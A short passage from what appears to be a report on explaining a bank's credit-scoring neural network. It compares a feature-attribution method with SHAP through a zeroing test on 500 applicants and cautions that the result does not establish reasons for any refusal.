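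The report shows at most that, for these 500 applicants, setting the method's top three columns to zero lowered this network's estimate by an average of 0.12 more than setting SHAP's top three to zero. This result isn't enough for the bank to tell any applicant that those columns were the reasons for a refusal.
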